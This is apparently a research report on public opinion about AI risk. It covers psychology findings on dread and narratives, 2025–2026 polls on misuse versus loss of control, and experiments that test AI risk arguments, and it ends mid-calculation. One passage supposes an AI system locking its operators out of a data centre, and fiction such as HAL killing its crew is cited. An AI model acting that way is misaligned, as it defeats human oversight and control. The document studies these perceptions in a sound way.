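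In all three countries, people avoided whatever the terrorists had attacked, but the further harm depended on what people did instead. Similarly, a government alarmed by AI-assisted terrorism might pay for checks on orders of synthetic DNA or reassign staff who were working on a larger danger, and we can't tell which from its level of dread.

### Neglecting the probability

Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other students imagined a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

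| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance of each outcome rose 99-fold, the amount students would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. They seemed to react to the thought of a shock and hardly at all to its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this *probability neglect* and argued that it can push governments to regulate unlikely but frightening risks too heavily.

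Suppose a frightened voter learns that the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 0.1% rather than 1%. Other things being equal, the danger now deserves a tenth of the attention, but if she neglects probability, she would want almost the same measures as before. It would matter just as little to her whether experts put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% or 10%.

The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when either had only a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, tested this one on thousands of people and found no such reversal.

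People may neglect probability for reasons other than emotion. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability, but not a shock, a kiss or even a dull household object. If so, people may neglect the probability of an AI catastrophe even when the description is unemotional.

### Getting lost in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that stories persuade people by absorbing them, a process they called *narrative transportation*. An absorbed reader pictures the events, cares about the characters and stops looking for flaws in the argument. Green and Brock measured absorption with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether readers had felt mentally involved in the story.

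In Green and Brock's best-known experiments, students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story tended to think such violence was more common and to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients. They also circled fewer passages when asked to mark any that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

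This suggests that a novel about an AI takeover could change readers' beliefs even if they know it is made up. They might also miss a far-fetched step in the plot. But Green and Brock mostly compared readers who happened to be more or less absorbed, and their attempts to control absorption through reading instructions had mixed success. Someone who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping for that reason.

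Experiments that randomly assign people to read a story or not avoid this problem. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled such studies in 2016 and found that stories had average correlations of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 is roughly what we would see if 59 out of 100 people who got the story ended up on its side of the midpoint, compared with 41 out of 100 people who didn't get it. In 2015, Fuyuan Shen and colleagues found a smaller average correlation of 0.06 across 25 studies of health messages, which is equivalent to roughly 53 out of 100 people compared with 47.

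These averages do not show that stories are more persuasive than good arguments. A 2015 meta-analysis of health communication studies, led by Simon Zebregs, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. Campaigners might therefore do better with statistical evidence if they want people to think an AI takeover is more likely, and with a story if they want people to write to their representatives. Traci Freling and colleagues found in 2020 that statistics were generally more persuasive than anecdotes. Anecdotes became more persuasive relative to statistics when the threat was severe or concerned people's own health, and both would be true of an AI-made epidemic.

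A story's effects on beliefs can last at least a few weeks. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) had students read a story that contained false claims, and found that it influenced their beliefs more two weeks later than straight after reading. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember that it came from fiction. In 2020, Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker pooled the fairly small number of experiments with a follow-up and found that stories still had an advantage over other messages. Few such studies last long enough to show whether a story about AI would affect someone's vote a year later.

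### Vivid detail and named victims

Vividness without a story has little effect on people's judgments. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found that concrete wording, photographs and video usually made no difference. Individual case histories did tend to outweigh statistics, but the two differ in more than vividness.

Taylor and Thompson suspected that laboratory experiments miss part of the effect of vividness, because participants read whatever the researcher gives them, however dull. On a news site, readers can skip a dull warning about AI for something else on the page, so a vivid warning may persuade more people simply because more people read it.

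Campaigners may also overrate vividness because people generally do. In a 1988 study by Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues, vivid messages were no more persuasive than plain ones, but people expected them to be more persuasive to others. Blondé and Girandola's 2016 meta-analysis, however, reports a small positive effect on average.

Vividness sometimes backfires, which the average does not show. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found in 1993 that when people had no reason to pay close attention, colourful details made a message less memorable and less persuasive. Smith and Shaffer's study of alcohol warnings found that vivid language helped people process a message when the images fitted its point and hindered them when the images did not. In 2011, Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that vividness helped when it was confined to a strong central argument, but the benefit disappeared when they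 made the surrounding details vivid as well.

Charities often rely on the related *identifiable-victim effect*, in which people give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average donation to $1.43.

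Later evidence for this finding is weak. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of just 0.05. In a 2023 paper, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Naming a victim probably does little on its own to make a warning about AI more persuasive.

### Misuse and misalignment compared

Misuse seems to make the better story. It has a villain, victims, and precedents, such as the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If the availability heuristic works as Tversky and Kahneman thought, these precedents should also make people judge misuse more likely.

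Harm may seem greater when someone caused it on purpose. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) showed people a series of costs to a town whose river had dried up and asked them to estimate the total. People who had read that a man diverted the water on purpose overestimated the total, while those who had read about a drought were roughly right. Similarly, a million deaths from a terrorist's virus could seem worse than a million deaths from an AI system whose developers made an honest mistake.

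Misalignment has a better chance of persuading people through dread. An engineered epidemic and an AI takeover would both be deadly, catastrophic and involuntary, but only the takeover is uncontrollable by definition. Misalignment is also more unknown, though the Italian results suggest that this adds little to perceived risk. However, the German respondents rated misuse by criminals as riskier than AI that humans can no longer control, but this may be due to how the statements were worded.

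Probability neglect, if it is real, would make whichever scenario people find more horrifying more persuasive. The effect would be largest for a danger that many people consider very unlikely, which for much of the public is probably the takeover.

A writer could also give misalignment a villain, but misalignment needs no malice, so a machine that hates people would misrepresent it. Audiences had no trouble following HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Green and Brock's results suggest that the story need not be less persuasive because it is fictional. But if Smith and Shaffer are right, a detail like glowing red eyes would distract an audience from the argument about misalignment, whereas a scene of engineers locked out of their own system would illustrate it.

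These predictions are about warnings of events that have not happened, and one real incident could change the order. Slovic argued that an accident frightens people partly because it signals what might come next, and that this signal is strongest for hazards that score high on both dread and the unknown. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it led to much stricter regulation and lasting opposition to nuclear power. The public might be far more alarmed if an AI system locked its operators out of a data centre for an afternoon and hurt no one than if a terrorist used AI to kill ten people, because the killer might seem like one more terrorist.

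## Opinion polls on misuse, loss of control and everyday harms

When pollsters make Americans choose, more say they worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. Most worry about both, though, and very few put AI among the country's biggest problems. These results also depend on the wording of the question, which can turn a minority into a majority.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

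The most direct comparison comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September. Asked which danger concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

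We would expect this order if misuse makes the better story, but there are other explanations. People have already met AI in scams and fake videos, so they have evidence of misuse as well as stories about it. The misuse option is also broader. It covers everything from a forged video to an engineered virus, so someone who chose it may never have thought about biological weapons. The loss-of-control option requires respondents to have some idea of what an autonomous agent is.

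In the same poll, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least about half of the people who chose misuse must be among them, because the 47% of respondents who did not choose misuse can account for at most 47 of those 73 points, leaving at least 26 from those who did. The survival question didn't specify how AI might threaten humanity, so some respondents may have pictured a terrorist's virus and others an AI takeover.

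Other polls that autumn also found widespread fear. The London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

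In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked what the government's priorities on AI should be. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation.

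| Poll | Question | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Which is more concerning, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents harming it? | Choice of one | People 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Rating | Very or somewhat: 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Rating | At least moderate: 63% |
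| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Rating | Extremely or very: about 80% |

Few comparable polls exist from other countries. The closest is the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, whose respondents rated misuse by criminals as riskier than AI that humans can no longer control. They rated each statement separately instead of choosing between them, so a shared question format doesn't explain the agreement with Quinnipiac's result. However, the survey covers only one country and came two years before Quinnipiac's.

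### Everyday harms

Most Americans also expect AI to do more ordinary damage. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, asking whether AI's effect on various parts of American life over the next ten years would be positive, negative or an equal mix. Of those surveyed, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news.

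Only 39% expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, lower than any of those figures. People may have been weighing these harms against benefits they also expected. In the centre's previous survey, from February and March, 57% thought AI would be good for medical research.

People tend to worry more about the country than about themselves. In April, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives. In September, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of U.S. workers feared technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

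Annenberg asked people what they expect to happen, and 69% expected harm to privacy. Quinnipiac asked whether a possibility concerned them, and 73% were concerned about human survival. Because the questions differ, the similar figures don't show that people find the two about equally worrying. Someone could be almost sure that AI will erode their privacy, give human extinction a 1% chance, and count towards both figures. The AP-NORC poll allows a fairer comparison because it used the same scale for human control and for jobs, and the two came out nearly level.

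Opinion about something concrete and local can change quickly while opinion about AI in general does not. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the rise can't be explained by a change in who was surveyed. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

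### AI among other public problems

All of these polls asked directly about AI, but when people compare it with other problems, it ranks low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In June 2025, it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

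A year later, AI still ranked low in the United States. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list. AI was the first choice of 1% and among the top two for 4%, compared with 29% and 46% for the cost of living.

Even people who expect AI to wipe out humanity rarely rank it among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by The Argument, a magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

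Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That fits the gap between people's fears for the country's jobs and for their own. But some of these voters may think extinction is likely only in the distant future, or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have had no view until the pollster asked, and picked an answer they didn't hold firmly.

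The polls by Puck and The Argument predate several AI leaders' public warnings in September. Those warnings do not seem to have made AI a top priority for voters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' leading priorities at the end of October were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

Rankings may still understate how much people care about AI, because they list it separately from the things it affects. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If Puck had asked him to name the country's biggest issue, he could well have picked "jobs and the economy", and his answer would not have counted as concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. They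 conclude that campaigners should talk about those pressures, citing their own message test, in which extinction was the weakest theme.

### How the format changes the answer

A rating question lets people call every danger very serious, while a ranking makes them put one above another. Suppose a woman's worry about misuse is 9 out of 10 and her worry about an AI takeover is 8. A rating question would count her as worried about both, but Quinnipiac's question, which made people choose between two dangers, would count her only for misuse. If most people were like her, misuse would win by a wide margin even though they feared a takeover almost as much. The 52% to 33% result therefore shows how many people lean each way, but not how strongly.

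The number of answer options also affects poll results. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. Gallup (2026) also reports a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% of Americans chose, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. The public therefore looks hostile in the first poll but undecided in the second. The middle option seems to have attracted more optimists than pessimists, since people who saw more harm outnumbered those who saw more good by about four to one in Gallup's poll but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. However, the questions were not identical, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference.

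Support for stopping AI development also varied between polls. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Supporters and opponents of a pause could each accurately quote the figure that suits them.

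The answer format also affects the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe, so a survey's average estimate of extinction risk needs the same caution.

### One survey, many levels of support

A June 2026 survey shows how much these choices matter for policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters in opt-in online panels. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes its work as independent research, but it also campaigns for stronger rules on advanced AI. It published the full wording of every question, so readers can check what voters were responding to.

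The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. Five of the eight appear below, with wording from its *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Proposal | Risks that the question named | Format | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models before release | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 59% |
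| Formal safety review before release | "Serious risks" | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 65% |
| Focus on safety review rather than AI opportunity | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to infrastructure | Choice of two | 69% |
| Companies must test systems before release | Bad actors turning AI into a weapon | Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | 71% |
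| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | Bioweapons, AI evading human control | Choice of two | 78% |

AIPI calls these framings, but they also describe different policies. A voter could reasonably want companies to test their own systems but not want government experts involved, so some of the 19-point spread may reflect real preferences rather than sensitivity to wording.

The survey also had three statements about control, and voters could only agree, disagree or say they weren't sure. More voters agreed with each statement than supported any of the oversight proposals. A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems had 86% support, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The third statement, which 84% agreed with, was that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful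 and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed.

Support was 59% when the question named only attacks by people, 78% when it named both dangers, and 82% to 86% when it was about control alone. The questions also differed in format, so the higher figures may not mean that loss of control persuades voters better than misuse. Voters who read about government testing also read that it could slow down American AI and give officials too much influence over private companies. Those who read about the off switch saw no argument against it, and people tend to agree with a statement when nobody presents the other side. The statement about Congress also combined a claim about risk with a demand for action, so voters who doubted the risk but liked the idea of Congress paying attention couldn't express both views.

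The 78% figure is the highest of the eight, but it can't show which danger persuaded people. The standards in that question had to address "extreme risks", including the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI evading human control. Most supporters may have had only bioweapons in mind, or only loss of control. They may also have disliked the alternative, which only 8% chose, in which AI makers would face no additional regulation and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

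Another question in the survey suggests that the opposing argument strongly affected support. It asked about shared safety standards with other countries and named bioweapons, loss of human control and cyberattacks, nearly the same dangers as before. Only 55% were in favor. Opponents in this question warned that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies, which evidently put some voters off.

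Support for a ban on more powerful systems shifted even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards, although AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times.

Party differences don't show which danger persuades whom either, because the gap reversed between two questions about similar attacks. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support government testing for national security risks, by 65% to 56%. But when the other question listed much the same attacks and asked whether the government should focus on safety review or on AI opportunity, Democrats were more likely to favor safety review, by 74% to 62%.

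Other advocacy groups have also combined different dangers in one question. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing weapons of mass destruction or by blackmailing users. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, but the result doesn't show which danger they were worried about.

AIPI could have separated the two dangers by writing two versions of its standards question, one that named only bioweapons and one that named only AI evading control. If it had shown each version to a random half of the voters and kept everything else the same, a difference in support would have been due to the danger named.

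Rutgers University, which unlike AIPI is not campaigning on the issue, also found majority support for regulation. Its *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% figure is at the bottom of AIPI's range.

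AIPI's results by age are harder to reconcile with other surveys. It found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC also found young people more concerned. Young people who sign up for online panels may be unusually fond of technology, or the different questions may bring out different worries.

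### What the news did to the numbers

The September polls coincided with prominent warnings about AI from within the industry. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher had just quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Politico's pollsters began interviewing within days.

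Questions that pollsters had asked before the news gave similar results after it, which suggests that these warnings did not cause the high levels of fear. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives also barely changed between March and September.

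Fear of extinction may have grown more than these general attitudes, but the two polls that suggest this used different wording. In The Argument's poll before the warnings, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In Politico's poll after them, 37% of adults called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. People can consider a risk significant without thinking the outcome is likely, so the wording alone could explain the ten-point difference.

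The news may also have pushed the parties apart. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. President Trump had dismissed the warnings between the two polls, which may have reassured his supporters. The two organisations also use different samples and answer options, which may explain some of the change.

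A poll can show what people fear but not what made them fear it. Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said people relate to it. The film may have made him fear AI, or he may just have used it as a quick way to describe a fear he got from the news or his job.

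## Randomised experiments with AI risk arguments and articles

Experiments so far suggest that a short written argument about AI risk barely changes how likely people think a catastrophe is, that a frightening article makes the danger seem greater, and that longer descriptions add little or no concern. The experiments do not settle whether warnings about misuse or misalignment are more persuasive.

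### Surveys without a comparison group

Some of the largest effects come from surveys without a control group, which would have answered the same questions without seeing a warning about AI. In March 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, reported on ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

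We can't tell how much of that rise the articles and videos caused. Someone who answers a question, sees a warning and gets the same question again can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Thinking about extinction for a few minutes might also raise estimates whatever the article says, as imagining a Carter victory raised estimates of his chances in Carroll's election experiment.

One of the Observatory's measures was also biased towards showing an effect. It counted people as more aware if their estimate rose, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or fell. People rarely give exactly the same number twice, so some estimates would rise by chance even if the warning had no effect, and the measure didn't offset these against the estimates that fell.

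In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard presenting the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

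Newcomers were the most likely to change their minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come to an event about a book with that title, and about half of the roughly 180 are missing from the comparison. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced.

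### Ten arguments and a text about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a more informative test, though its organisers call it small and scrappy. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read either one of ten arguments for worrying about this or a control text, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

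In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. In a group of 500, that is about 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the starting average of 24% and median of 11%.

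Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, the survey listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. It compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so the rounds could have differed in other ways, but a swing this large is hard to attribute to chance.

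Campaigners seldom get to make their case unopposed, so this result may matter more to them than the 1.3-point rise. Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, but the audience still became more worried. This may be because Soares could answer each objection as it came up, whereas AI Impacts left its objections unanswered, or because the Harvard audience was friendlier.

AI Impacts also compared the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates.

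| Place | What the arguments were about |
|---|---|
| Top | Human processes getting out of hand: powerful people with conflicting values, AI that helps to make catastrophic weapons, events that move too fast to control |
| Middle | Bad new agents: AI as a second, smarter species, capable systems with the wrong goals, people losing control because AI is more competent |
| Near the bottom | Systems that nobody understands, the sheer size of AI's impact, many AI systems interacting, and the control text |
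| Last | Expert opinion |

Of these arguments, the one about weapons is closest to misuse, and the one about systems with the wrong goals is closest to misalignment. At first glance, misuse was therefore more persuasive. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans using AI than about AI acting alone.

The results for the control text are a good reason to doubt this ranking. AI Impacts introduced the text, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production, which is no reason to think extinction more likely. Yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 texts, and two of the real arguments did even worse at raising estimates. If a measure doesn't reliably separate arguments about extinction from a text about music, we can't trust it to rank good arguments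 about extinction that differ only slightly in quality.

The groups were also small, with 500 people split among 11 texts, or about 45 readers each. At the average rates, 9 of them would raise their estimate and 7 would lower it, so two or three different answers could move an argument several places in the ranking. The control group was just as small, so it is hard to know how much of the 1.3-point rise would have happened without an argument.

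Expert opinion may have come last mainly because of the number in the text, not because it was unpersuasive. The text said that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, and a commenter on the post suggested that people had moved towards that number. Someone who starts at 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower her estimate, and will do so only if she trusts the experts. The same sentence might have raised the estimate of someone who started at 1%.

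The mismatch between ratings and estimates is also a reason to be wary of studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds. Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The article used an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it and can't tell which candidates are honest. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Such reports are weak evidence that people really changed their minds, because some participants in the AI Impacts study praised an argument and lowered their estimates in the same sitting. The analogy may well still be a good way to make misalignment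 easy to picture.

### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

People's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is depend partly on how they enter them. AI Impacts had some participants type a number, others drag a slider and others click a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, thinks this is because two of the buttons were labelled "<1%" and "1-5%", which made low answers seem acceptable. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely might type 10% because it sounds small, but pick 1-5% when they see it on a button.

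The response format also affects how much people seem to change their minds. Participants who used sliders changed their answers more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their original spot again. Buttons can hide a change or exaggerate it. If one button covers 5–25%, someone who goes from 6% to 24% gives the same answer twice, while someone who goes from 24% to 26% moves up a category.

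The rise in the Harvard survey's median is misleading. The survey offered seven ranges, four of which started at 40% or higher. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about 6 points. The median could not have risen by less than 20 points, because the midpoints of those two ranges are 20 points apart.

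A 2023 survey led by Katja Grace asked AI researchers nearly the same question but let them write any number. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. These figures don't show that the Harvard audience was ten times as worried as the researchers, because the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which makes a bad outcome more likely. The Harvard audience was also self-selected, and it answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced a great deal. Nobody knows how much of the gap arose because the Harvard audience answered with buttons.

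### Fear, hope and support for rules

The warning that makes a danger seem greatest may not win the most support for action against it. Johanna Roniger tested this for a master's dissertation at Oxford by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read no article. Each of the other three read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one started with fear and ended with hope.

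| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
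| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

Part of the fearful article's effect was at the two ends of the seven-point scale. In the control group, which read no article, 2% of participants gave existential risk from AI the highest score, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share who gave it the lowest score was about a third of that in the control group. If the groups were of equal size, roughly 20 more people gave the highest score in the fearful-article group than in the control group.

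Roniger found that people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, so the hopeful article's success was not due to fear putting people off rules. Compared with readers of the fearful article, its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. People can back a measure that looks effective without becoming more worried, like the listener in the earlier example of DNA checks. A pause is different, because the main reason to stop work for six months is that carrying on seems dangerous, and participants who felt hopeful were less likely to support one.

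The experiment has a proper control group but only one article for each emotion. The hopeful article described work on reducing the risks, so its readers learned facts that readers of the fearful article did not, and those facts could have raised support for regulation regardless of tone. The links between feelings and opinions are also less certain than the differences between groups, because the experiment randomised which article people read but not how they felt.

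Roniger also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which raises the chance that some results look significant by luck. All three articles described both misuse and misalignment, so the experiment can't show which of the two risks frightened people. Asked about follow-up work, Roniger suggested testing ways to explain misalignment, such as analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios.

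### Short and long descriptions

If vivid detail makes AI risks more worrying, people who read examples of each risk should be more concerned than people who read only a definition. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an experiment that made this comparison, run by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies and teaches reasoning. In October 2025, the organisation asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Everyone rated all 16, in random order. The problems ranked as follows.

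| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Job losses | 12 | Secret use of AI |
| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality AI content |
| 7 | Handing more control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
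| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering by AI systems |

In each of the top three, people use AI against other people. Participants were also more concerned about weapons that choose their own targets than about superintelligence. The order fits experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, people in those experiments worried more about immediate risks than speculative ones.

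The top three problems scored clearly higher than the bottom 12, but many of the other scores were too close to rank reliably. Every problem except suffering by AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others (the average correlation between two problems was 0.48).

The wording may have put superintelligence at a disadvantage. Its definition called it a "hypothetical scenario" that was "potentially" harmful, while the definition of autonomous weapons described machines that can kill without meaningful human oversight. The list also left out biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so it can't be used to compare the most catastrophic kinds of misuse with loss of control.

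Clearer Thinking tested the effect of detail by giving 200 participants only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The second group's average concern was 0.14 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that detailed descriptions do not meaningfully increase concern and that extra vividness did not reliably increase it.

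The sample was too small to support such a firm conclusion. We can estimate what it could have detected if we know the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The median participant had an average concern of 2.63, and three-quarters of participants were above 2. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 0.9. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups, known as its standard error, is then:

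0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.09

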